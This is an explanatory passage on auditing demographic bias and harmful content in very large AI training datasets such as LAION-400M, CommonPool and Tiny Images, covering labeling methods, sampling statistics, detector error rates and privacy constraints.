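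The auditors used a program that finds people in photographs and draws a box around each one. They set it to accept doubtful cases, preferring some false boxes to many missed people, and it drew about 277 million boxes. They discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. One person checked 200 images and found 165 of them correct. In 20, the program had drawn a box around something that was not a person, and in 15 it had missed somebody.

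The researchers next gave each box a perceived label, which is a gender or ethnicity that a person or program assigns from appearance, not one stated by the person shown. For gender, they ran three vision-language models on a sample of three million boxes. Each model labeled each box "female", "male", "mixed" (for a box with people of different genders) or "unclear". The researchers kept 25,000 boxes for each label, and nearly all of these had received the same label from all three models. They used most of these boxes to train a smaller classifier, which then labeled all 200 million boxes. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on boxes held back from training.

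They labeled ethnicity in much the same way, with seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. To find enough examples of each, they searched the captions for related countries and terms. The resulting classifier was 87.4% accurate.

Requiring three models to agree removes many isolated errors, but it can't remove a stereotype that all three share. It also removes most hard cases from both the training examples and the test, so the accuracy figures are probably too high. A comparison with human judgment is more informative. Two people labeled 648 images, and for ethnicity the average Cohen's kappa between the classifier and a human was 0.638, compared with 0.654 between the two humans.

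The classifier therefore agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other. This is about as much as can be expected of a program that imitates human perception, but it also means that perceived ethnicity is itself uncertain. Disagreement was high for the White, Latino and Middle Eastern groups, which matters because the audit's largest result concerns the Middle Eastern group. The humans and the classifier never confused men with women, though they sometimes disagreed about whether a box was unclear or mixed. The labels have no nonbinary category, which Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation.

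### Who appears, and with which words

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The classifier marked ethnicity as unclear in more than half the boxes. White people appear in about 28% of all boxes, which is more than half of those with a definite ethnicity label and about four times the share of the next largest group, Black people.

To measure association, Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud", "terrorist" and "arrest". They left out images with unclear or mixed labels and calculated the relative change in each group's share:

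Δ = (share among crime-word images − share in the whole dataset) / share in the whole dataset

Suppose that 2% of all images in the dataset show people perceived as Middle Eastern, and that 6.12% of the crime-word images do. Then Δ = (6.12 − 2) / 2 = 2.06, an increase of 206%. The researchers found this increase for the group, but the 2% is only illustrative.

| Perceived group | Relative change | Images found for every 100 expected |
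|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 157 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 306 |
| Black | +51% | 151 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 120 |
| Latino | +19% | 119 |
| South Asian | +13% | 113 |
| East Asian | −22% | 78 |
| White | −22% | 78 |

Relative change can make a shift in a small group look larger than a shift in a big one, even when it is smaller in percentage points. If White people made up 60% of the dataset, a 22% fall would take them to about 47%, a loss of 13 percentage points, compared with a gain of four points for the Middle Eastern group in the worked case.

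A caption can also contain a crime word without calling anyone a criminal. The list includes "prosecution", "suspect", "acquittal" and "corruption", so a photograph of a prosecutor or an anti-corruption campaigner would count. Some words, such as "battery" and "conviction", also have meanings unrelated to crime. These accidental matches add noise, but they are unlikely to explain why one group's share tripled.

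A second measure gave a similar result. The researchers used a program that scores the emotional tone of words and set aside neutral captions. Among the rest, 33% of captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. The highest share for any ethnic group was 40%, for people perceived as Middle Eastern. Trained sentiment classifiers showed the same pattern.

They also looked for topics without choosing the words in advance. A model described each person, and the researchers calculated which of 2,392 topics occurred with each combination of gender and ethnicity more often than chance would predict. Middle Eastern men were strongly linked to weapons and the military, Southeast Asian women to markets and food, and White men to health and aging. The method also linked Black women to volcanic eruptions, which the researchers could not explain. Researchers would need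 to check the images before treating an unexpected topic like this as a finding about the dataset.

### Do models reproduce the skew?

For the transfer test, Girrbach and colleagues took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two lists and kept the 2,617 entries that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the captions that contained it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share of those that showed women.

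The researchers then measured gender bias in two kinds of model. CLIP scores how well a text fits an image, so they compared each word's average fit with pictures of women and with pictures of men. Stable Diffusion generates images from text, so they used it to generate pictures of each kind of person, aiming for 100 usable pictures per word, and counted the women.

Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to predict a model's bias on each word from the share of women in the data. The line's R², the fraction of the variation between words that it accounts for, was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which pictures of men and women they used. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.63 and 0.64. The researchers summarize these results as 60% to 70%.

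The result establishes that the words with the most male images in LAION-400M tend to be the ones the models treat as most male. It does not mean that 60% to 70% of the models' bias comes from the data, because R² does not measure that. If a model drew every kind of person with exactly 20 percentage points fewer women than the data contained, the line would fit perfectly and R² would be 1, even though the model was adding a large bias of its own. The variation the line misses could come from indirect associations between words, the training process, or errors in the labels.

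The same test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not White. If a word appears in 100 captions and a group makes up 2% of the people shown, about two of the images would show that group. One image more or fewer would change the group's share by half. The dataset had too few images of these groups to measure how their portrayal affects a model.

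### From correlation to cause

A good fit does not prove that these images caused these biases. The same stereotypes occur across the web, so counts from LAION-400M might also predict the bias of a model trained on a different web collection. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, trained it on parts of a later LAION dataset, and it interprets text with a component that OpenAI trained on a proprietary dataset. Some of its bias may come from data that Girrbach and colleagues never saw.

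Comparisons between a model and its training data can also go wrong if the training captions differ from the prompts. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion and its training data. It measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures. For engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones. The distance from 50% therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an apparent amplification of 15 points.

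But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. Seshadri and colleagues' prompts, such as a request for a photo of an engineer's face, never mentioned gender. Among the engineer captions that also left it out, only 10% of the pictures showed women, the same share as in the generated images. Across all the occupations, most of the apparent amplification disappeared when the researchers compared the generated images with pictures whose captions resembled the prompts.

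| Training captions used in the comparison | Apparent amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

Researchers have to change the data, keep everything else the same, train again and compare the results to test for a cause. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training data and saved copies from different points in training. The researchers took an early copy, found occupations for which it showed gender bias, and went back to the copy saved just before it. In the documents the model had read between the two copies, they swapped the pronouns wherever one of those occupations appeared, for example from "he" to "she". They then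 repeated that stretch of training with the documents in their original order.

Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias by giving the model sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, then asking which person the pronoun referred to. A biased model is right more often when the pronoun fits the stereotype. This gap in accuracy shrank in both model sizes they tested, for both male and female stereotypes. They repeated each run three times because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. They stress that a cause in this sense need not be the only one.

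In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on image-text data with and without a balance between groups. Balancing reduced the models' tendency to favor "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no reason to choose either, while adding more data did not. The data used last had a large effect, even when they took up only 10% of the training. Two models trained on the same dataset in different orders could therefore learn different biases, which an audit that only counts images would miss.

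A causal test of the crime result would need a second version of LAION-400M in which crime words appeared with each ethnic group at the same rate as in the dataset as a whole. Researchers would train several CLIP models from scratch on each version and compare how readily they matched faces with the word "criminal". The audit's labels make such a dataset possible, but the training would be expensive.

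### Does a larger dataset dilute the problem?

Developers sometimes hope that harmful material will matter less in a larger dataset. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* by comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion image-caption pairs. They drew 100,000 random captions from each of the datasets' files, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A program then estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at someone or aggressive.

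With a cutoff of 50%, the program flagged 0.298% of the captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, a relative increase of about 15%. The researchers report a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger's. These low rates still amount to roughly 1.2 million captions in the smaller dataset and 8 million in the larger.

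Something other than size may explain the increase. The makers of LAION-400M discarded pairs whose image and caption scored below 0.3 for similarity, but they lowered the limit to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues suggest that this looser filter, or a worse selection of web pages, could be the cause. If so, a large dataset with a strict filter might have been no worse than the small one.

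They also compared two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on each dataset. They tested both on the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardized portraits of 597 people who consented, were paid, and stated their own race and gender. For each portrait, the model chose from eight descriptions: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

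| Result | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| All faces matched with "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black men matched with "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women matched with "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |

These percentages depend on the list of answers. Seven of the eight descriptions are insulting, and the eighth, "human being", is an odd caption for a portrait, so the list has no natural option. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels, another sentence template or a different architecture could reverse the results. The two models may also differ in details of their training. The comparison is therefore good evidence against assuming that size removes the problem, though it only weakly supports the claim that every larger dataset makes models more racist. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about gender in a more controlled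 experiment.

### Auditing text

Auditors of text datasets search for words that name groups. For *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025), Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM sampled more than three million English documents from Common Crawl and searched them for 97 such words. A plain search returns many false matches, because "blind" can describe a date and "Asian" can describe a dish, so the team trained a classifier to keep only the sentences in which the word referred to a person. They used a second classifier to label whether each sentence presented that person positively, neutrally or negatively.

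Udagawa and colleagues first calculated how much more often each word occurred with one group than with the average group. For "Arab", this produced mostly names and nationalities, such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanese", which reveal little about stereotypes. When they also took the tone of the sentence into account, the negative list for Arabs included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the positive list included "generosity" and "hospitality".

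Surprisingly, white people had the largest share of negative sentences of any racial group, at over 20%. Many of these sentences concerned racists and supremacists. This is probably because writers choose when to mention race. They seldom mention that a chemist in a news story is white, but they have to mention race when the story is about white supremacists. The figure covers only sentences that name a group, which may be very different from all the sentences about its members. The LAION audit had less of this problem because the classifier could label people whose captions never mentioned ethnicity.

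Udagawa and colleagues found that removing negative sentences weakened the associations, but they did not train a model on the filtered text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared a text dataset with the models trained on it. They searched Dolma, the open training data of the first OLMo model, for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

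On average, an occupation in Dolma was 25 percentage points away from an even split between men and women. The average was 35 points in text from the basic version of OLMo and 25 points in text from a version that the developers had trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. However, the further-trained version wrote about women more than men in most occupations, reversing the pattern in Dolma. Thaler and colleagues had to prompt the two versions differently, which may account for part of the change.

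Later training can also change a model's bias in ways an auditor would not predict from the data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of further training and 3.1 times as high after the last. Yet the examples in that first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. An auditor who checked only how those examples described each occupation would have predicted a shift toward men.

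*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) found an even looser connection between a model's associations and its training data. It reports 32 statistically significant associations between ethnic groups and descriptive words in a model trained on hospital notes. Of these, 21 contradicted the pattern in the notes, so an auditor with access to only the notes would have been wrong about most of them. The number of associations is small, and some may come from the model's earlier training on other text.

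Together with the LAION result, these studies suggest that training data best predict a model's bias when the model has learned directly from them and had little further training. Most commercial chatbots have gone through several more stages of training, so even a complete audit of their original training data could not replace a test of the finished product.

### What if the skew is in the world?

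A common objection to these audits is that a dataset may reflect reality. Most engineers are men, so a collection of photographs in which most engineers are men may be accurate. On this view, an auditor who calls the collection biased is objecting to the makeup of the profession rather than to an error in the data.

Researchers can check some skews in a dataset against real-world statistics. Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with US labor statistics and found that most occupations appeared with female words less often than women's share of those jobs would predict. US figures are an imperfect standard for text from the whole English-speaking web, but a reasonable one because Dolma draws heavily on Western sources.

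The crime result is harder to check because Girrbach and colleagues compared each group's presence in crime-related captions with its share of LAION-400M, not with data on crime. The captions could all be true and still not represent offenders as a whole, because they reflect what editors chose to publish. People perceived as Middle Eastern also appear in only a small fraction of the images, so the dataset has relatively few pictures of their ordinary lives to balance the news about terrorism and war.

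An accurate average can still lead a model to make errors about individuals. The people in the Chicago Face Database had agreed to pose for researchers in identical gray T-shirts. No crime statistic could justify a model matching 77% of the Black men among them with the word "criminal", because nothing in the pictures was evidence of a crime. For an image generator, however, it is a matter of judgment whether pictures of engineers should reflect the proportions of men and women in the workforce, show equal numbers of each, or vary with the request.

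The result of a bias audit depends on the standard of comparison. In the training images that Seshadri and colleagues examined, 25% of the engineers were women. That is half the share an even split would give, but if women held 20% of engineering jobs, the same images would overrepresent them. Both comparisons are valid, and readers should know if an auditor has chosen to report only one.

Authors following the NeurIPS Code of Ethics consider how well a dataset represents its intended population, but they choose that population themselves. The company with a billion photographs would first have to define it, for instance as all doctors now working in the countries where it sells its image generator. A reviewer could then compare the company's count of female doctors with official statistics, but would still have to rely on the company for the count.

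## Why is a very large dataset hard to check even with full access?

Size is hardly an obstacle to a simple count. Suppose the company draws 10,000 photographs at random from those captioned as showing doctors. An employee who spends ten seconds on each, noting whether the doctor looks like a man or a woman, will finish in about 28 hours. If the employee's labels are right, the share of women in the sample will usually be within one percentage point of the share in the full set. That margin is practically the same for a million such photographs as for a billion. Size becomes a problem when auditors look for rare content or compare small groups, and full access does not help if the data lack the information they need.

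### Finding rare items by sampling

Suppose a fraction p of the items in a dataset are harmful. The chance that a random item is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n random items are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. For an auditor to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful item, the chance of seeing none must be 5%. This happens when np is about 3, so the auditor has to sample about 3/p items.

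If one item in a million is harmful, an auditor needs to check about 3 million randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten seconds each, that takes some 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A dataset of 400 million items would contain about 400 harmful ones, and the auditor would on average have found three of them after four years.

An auditor who reads a sample of 10,000 captions and finds none harmful can be fairly confident only that fewer than three in 10,000 across the whole dataset are harmful. In a dataset of 400 million captions, as many as 120,000 could still be harmful.

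Many auditors of the largest open datasets cannot store them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal information in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. They had room for only a random 0.1% of it, and those 12.8 million items were still far too many to look at. To find résumés, they used a program to read the text inside the images and searched that text for terms such as "curriculum vitae". Of the 3,634 matching images they could download, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They then searched for the people named and confirmed 168 as real by matching at least three details to an online profile or news story.

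From those 168, the researchers estimated that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. This is a minimum, because a keyword search misses some résumés and some real people have no public profile. A search of the captions turned up about 14,000 more candidates, too many for the researchers to check. A random sample can support an estimate of the total, but it does not show where the other images are, so nobody could use it to remove them.

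For similar reasons, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) used CommonPool subsets of up to 128 million items to examine how people and websites signal that they do not consent to AI training. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) argues that even a representative sample can miss rare clusters of toxic text, and that harmful content may differ between languages. Its remedy is to index the full text of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, so that auditors can find every page that contains a given word, though they have to think of the word first.

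### Detectors and false alarms

A program can examine every item, which avoids the sampling problem, but it makes errors. Suppose a dataset of 400 million items contains 400 harmful ones, and a program flags 99% of the harmful items and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will find 396 of the harmful items, along with about 400,000 false alarms. A person checking the results would see about a thousand harmless items for every harmful one.

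Checking every flagged item would still take far less time than checking the whole dataset, about 1,100 hours instead of 1.1 million. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the dataset contained any harmful items could check 3,000 randomly chosen flagged items in about eight hours, with a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful item. A better detector would also help, though even a false-alarm rate of 0.001% would mean ten false alarms for every harmful item found.

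The four items the detector missed are much harder to find, since they are hidden among almost 400 million unflagged ones. For the same reason, an auditor can't confirm the 99% sensitivity by sampling the dataset. That figure has to come from a test on known examples, which may be easier to recognize than the ones in the data.

CommonPool's makers ran a face detector so that the download program could blur faces. Hong and colleagues tested it by running a second, commercial detector on 100,000 random images. The second detector found faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and saw real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in the rest. This implies that the first detector missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset, not counting any that both detectors missed.

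Most of the missed faces were small. In a comparison of 400 caught and 400 missed faces, the missed ones were also in darker images on average, and the second detector estimated that the people were younger. In a bias audit, a detector that misses some kinds of people more often will make them look rarer than they are. Hong and colleagues note that earlier research found face detection less accurate for some skin tones, although the darkness of an image also depends on the lighting.

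Developers can delete everything the detector flags without checking it. In the example, that would remove nearly all the illegal or dangerous material and only 0.1% of the data. But the wrongly deleted pictures might be mostly of one kind. A nudity filter that misclassified pictures of swimmers as pornography could remove most of the swimmers from the dataset while barely changing its size.

### Two datasets that their makers withdrew

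Torralba, Fergus and Freeman decided that they could not clean Tiny Images, their dataset and one of the withdrawn datasets that NeurIPS organizers later searched submissions for. Their paper, *80 million tiny images*, describes collecting 79,302,017 pictures from the internet and storing them at 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a computer icon. Each picture had a loose label, one of 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words.

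Some of the dataset's noun labels were racist or misogynistic slurs. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported them in *Large Datasets*, with counts of the images under each, and wrote that nobody had audited the dataset before. The dataset had been available since 2008 and its labels were a list of 75,062 words, so a simple search for slurs could have revealed the problem at any time.

*MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (The Next Web, 2020) reproduces the apology and explanation from the dataset's makers. They said manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because the dataset was too large and the images were too small for people to recognize reliably. Looking at every image once, for ten seconds each, would have taken about 220,000 hours. Deleting the offensive categories would have been easy but might have missed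 offensive images filed under inoffensive nouns.

Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, accept that nobody can go through very large datasets by hand, but they recommend smoke testing, the software engineering practice of running quick checks for the most likely failures. An auditor might check whether celebrity news sites supply too many of the pictures, or search for pornography and for profanity, which would have caught the slurs in Tiny Images.

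Prabhu and Birhane used a more elaborate version on a part of ImageNet with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs estimated the number, age and gender of the people in each category and scored the pictures for nudity. These results led the researchers to five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts, where they identified about 60 pornographic or voyeuristic pictures by hand. The scores made the search manageable, but the search gives little information about the other 995 categories. The programs' counts also differed, with one finding 97,678 people in the training images and another 132,201, or 35% more.

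Withdrawing a dataset does not remove its copies and offshoots. CIFAR-10, which researchers still use in 2026, is drawn from Tiny Images.

LAION-5B was over seventy times as large. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that made it, reported more than 5.85 billion entries, each a link to an image on the web with its caption. In December 2023, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included child sexual abuse images. According to LAION (2024), he had identified 1,008 links to such material, or about one in 5.8 million. An auditor would have needed to check a random sample of about 17 million images for a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. Thiel relied largely on matching digital fingerprints of the images against those of images already known to child-protection organizations.

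LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion entries in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched the organizations' lists, many of them probably dead. As a precaution, it also dropped about 65 million other entries from one edition and 176 million from a stricter one. LAION had filtered the original dataset before release, and concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended the improvements. But the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data.

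Fingerprints work because experts already have a list of the images they are looking for. Nobody could compile such a list for dataset bias, because a photograph of a male doctor is harmless on its own. The skew appears only when an auditor counts the men and women among all the doctors, and doing that for a whole dataset requires labels for everyone in it.

### Correcting a count for wrong labels

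Labels from a program contain errors, and the errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share π of the people in a dataset belong to some group. The classifier has sensitivity s, the share of members it labels as members, and specificity c, the share of non-members it labels as non-members. The share q that it reports consists of correctly labeled members and wrongly labeled non-members:

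q = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for the true share gives:

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 14% of people as members of a group, the true share is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.85, or about 4.7%. Of every 1,000 people, about 47 are members, and the classifier recognizes 45 of them. It also labels 95 of the 953 non-members as members, for a total of 140. About two thirds of the people with the label therefore don't belong to the group, even though both error rates seem low.

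The formula corrects the total but can't identify the 95 people with the wrong label. It is also very sensitive to the assumed specificity when the group is small:

| Specificity | True share if the classifier reports 14% |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 4.7% |
| 0.92 | 6.9% |

An auditor has to label roughly 860 non-members by hand to estimate a specificity of about 0.90 to within two percentage points. Even that precision leaves the range in the table, from 2.4% to 6.9%. Perceived ethnicity also has no firm standard to test against, since the human annotators in the LAION-400M audit often disagreed with each other.

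Comparisons between settings are more robust if the error rates are the same in each. The first formula then implies that the observed difference between two shares is s + c − 1 times the true difference, or 85% of it in this example, so an auditor would understate a real difference but not find one where none exists.

Errors that depend on the setting are more dangerous. Suppose women make up half the doctors and half the nurses in a dataset, but the classifier mistakes 10% of the female doctors for men and 10% of the male nurses for women. It will report that 45% of the doctors and 55% of the nurses are women, a false gap of ten percentage points. This could happen in practice, since Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Auditors should therefore measure error rates separately in each setting they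 compare, which multiplies the manual work.

### Small groups in particular settings

An enormous dataset can contain very few examples of the people an auditor wants to study. The shares in this table are invented but not extreme, and the calculation assumes they are independent.

| People counted | Assumed share of the row above | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | | 1,000,000 |
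| Women | 45% | 450,000 |
| Women perceived as belonging to one small ethnic group | 2% | 9,000 |
| Those among them shown as pilots | 1 in 2,000 | 4.5 |

If the auditor found only one such pilot where 4.5 would be expected, the dataset might be skewed against these women, but chance alone would produce one or none about 6% of the time. The auditor also couldn't learn much from a single picture about how the dataset portrays these women. Estimating the share of them shown in a subordinate role to within ten percentage points would take about 100 pictures, and so a sample of over 20 million people.

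Errors in group labels make bias harder to check. If a group is 2% of the population, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of its members but wrongly assigns 1% of everyone else to it, about a third of the people labeled as members will be non-members, and any finding about the group will partly reflect them.

Auditors can search captions for more pictures of a small group, but captions mention gender and ethnicity selectively, so the pictures found this way may not be typical of the group.

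Checking many combinations also produces findings by accident. Two genders, seven ethnic groups and 220 occupations make 3,080 combinations. If an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level and the dataset had no skew at all, about 154 would look significant. A stricter threshold removes most of these false findings, but then each group needs more pictures before the auditor can detect a real skew. Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021), in *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, warn that discrimination against small groups outside the usual legal protections can go unnoticed unless someone looks for it deliberately. However, each group added to the audit makes the problem of accidental findings a little worse.

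### Demographic information that nobody collected

People could state their own gender and ethnicity far more reliably than a classifier can guess them, but makers of web datasets seldom have contact with the people in the pictures. CommonPool's makers, for example, collected links and captions from Common Crawl. The person in a picture may not have taken it, uploaded it or known it was online.

Captions rarely supply the missing demographic information. Hong and colleagues searched their 12.8 million CommonPool items for full names that appeared with a word for a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, checked the matches by hand, and found 142. The search was deliberately narrow and covered only English terms, but the result suggests how little identifiable demographic information comes with scraped pictures.

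Privacy law discourages organizations from collecting more data about people's sensitive traits. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars them from processing data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless they meet a specific condition, such as having the person's explicit consent. It makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but not for everything that others have posted about them. Oregon requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, including ethnic origin and transgender or nonbinary status. California instead lets residents limit how businesses use such data. Both states exempt much publicly available information, so their rules on scraped pictures are looser than the European ones.

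The European restrictions exist partly because governments and employers have used records of ethnicity and religion to discriminate. These restrictions also make it harder to find out whether a system discriminates, although the EU's AI Act permits some processing of sensitive data for bias checks. Chen and colleagues point out that statistical methods can estimate discrimination only to a limited extent when nobody knows who belongs to which group.

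Auditors therefore rely on proxies such as pronouns, names and appearance. These proxies misclassify some people and leave many others unclassified. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labeled about 28% of the boxes around people as White and over half as unclear. Even if every definite label were correct, the true share of White people could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 78%, because all or none of the people in the unclear boxes could be White. Calculating percentages from only the clear cases means assuming that the unclear ones are similar.

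Creating the labels also carries a risk, because a file that assigns an ethnicity to millions of pictures could be useful for surveillance. Girrbach and colleagues therefore release their gender and ethnicity labels only on request and under terms of use. CommonPool's makers recorded the position of each detected face in order to blur it, but anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces. Leaving the blurring on protects people's privacy but removes much of what an auditor would use to assign perceived labels.

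### When there is no single dataset

Auditors of LAION-400M had a single published list of images to refer to, although some of the images had disappeared. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their part of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. In about a fifth of the failures, the website refused the request, in some cases probably because it had started to block automated downloads. A later audit therefore covers somewhat different data from what the first models were trained on.

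Developers now also combine and filter several sources before training. *MONET* (2026) describes an image dataset merged from several collections, mainly from the web. Its developers kept images from one LAION dataset only if they also appeared in the cleaned re-release, which removed 1.29 million. They then ran three nudity detectors and deleted any image that at least one of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. If each detector missed 10% of such images and their errors were independent, all three would miss one in a thousand, but in practice detectors tend to fail on some of the same images. The developers also looked at the 100 images most similar to a few known examples and found nothing harmful. This check is more informative than looking at 100 random images, but they acknowledge that no filter can guarantee complete coverage of the remaining 118.6 million.

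Filtering of this kind makes a dataset safer but doesn't show whether it is balanced. An auditor would also need the discarded images to find out whether the filters removed some groups more than others.

Language models may be trained on data in several stages. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways to test whether particular documents were in a model's training data. It uses books and scientific papers for the first stage of training, and medical questions and synthetic text written by another model for a later one. Any skew in synthetic text may come from the model that wrote it or from the instructions that model received, so a bias auditor may have to examine those too.

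The amount of text from each source can also be misleading, because developers may repeat some text during training. If they train a model on 1% of the text ten times and on the rest once, that 1% makes up about 9% of the text used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, which don't exist until training begins. An auditor with full access would need the sources, filters, repetition counts and records of later training, and might still struggle to tell which of them had caused a bias in the finished model.

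### Audits with few manual labels

Because manual labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, present a method that needs between 100 and 1,000 manual labels for a dataset of faces. An existing program estimates each person's age and gender. People label skin type by hand, on a scale that dermatologists use, and these labels are used to train a second classifier, which labels the remaining faces. Statistical tests then compare the dataset with the world population, or the men in it with the women.

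The researchers tried this on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photographs of celebrities. Three people had labeled all of them by hand, so the researchers could compare the shortcut with a full audit. The skin-type classifier reached 76% accuracy on the generated faces only when at least an eighth of them had manual labels, a share near the top of the advertised range. On the celebrity photographs, its accuracy never exceeded 65%.

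Lafargue and colleagues therefore adjusted their tests for the classifier's errors. To compare a dataset with an expected distribution, they replaced a share of the classifier's labels, equal to its error rate, with random draws from the expected distribution, and repeated the test many times. This makes a result of no bias more likely. With the adjustment, 20 of 135 such tests showed no significant difference, compared with six without it. In the comparisons of men and women, a related adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, making 84 of them more lenient.

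The shortcut usually agreed with the full audit. On the generated faces, four of its 75 comparisons with the population and 11 of its 70 comparisons between men and women showed a difference that the full audit did not find. It also found real skews in the generated faces, where women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest.

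This adjustment differs from the correction for sensitivity and specificity. If the expected share is 5% for the earlier group, which had a true share of 4.7% and an observed share of 14%, the adjustment can't remove the error. The classifier is right about 90% of the time, so the test would replace about 10% of its labels. The observed share would fall only to about 13%, and with a large sample the test would still show a bias that does not exist. In other cases, the adjustment would hide a real bias. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of men and women tends to find no bias. They would rather encourage people to use the tool than put them off with false alarms, and they hope companies will use it to check training data under the AI Act.

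The low number of labels can be enough to measure a classifier's overall error rates, because the number needed does not increase with the size of the dataset. But a random 1,000 labels would include only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the people. If the classifier recognized 19 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be ten points lower than the measured 95%. The test sets were also much more uniform than a billion ordinary photographs, in which people may be small, partly hidden or in a crowd. The method measures who appears in a dataset but not what they appear with, so it would not detect the link between Middle Eastern faces and crime words in LAION-400M. Passing such a test would therefore be fairly weak evidence that a company's photographs were balanced, and readers could interpret the result properly only if the company also published the classifier's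 error rates for each group.

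## What can a conference reviewer establish about a proprietary dataset?

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should inspect their data for suspected bias, even when their company does not release the data. A reviewer sees only the paper and its checklist, so she usually has to rely on the authors' account of what they found.

Two sensible rules make it harder for a reviewer to check a proprietary dataset. NeurIPS hides each submission from reviewers who have shared an employer with its authors in the past three years. This prevents favoritism, but it also excludes the people most likely to know what the dataset contains. Reviewers also must not try to find out who the authors are, so if a company trained a model on its customers' photographs, the reviewer can't look up its terms of service to see whether the customers agreed.

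### Google's JFT-300M

JFT-300M is a collection of 300 million images that Google uses to train vision models and has never released. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google labeled the images with an algorithm that combined signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback. The algorithm started with over a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million labels in 18,291 categories, or about 1.25 labels per image.

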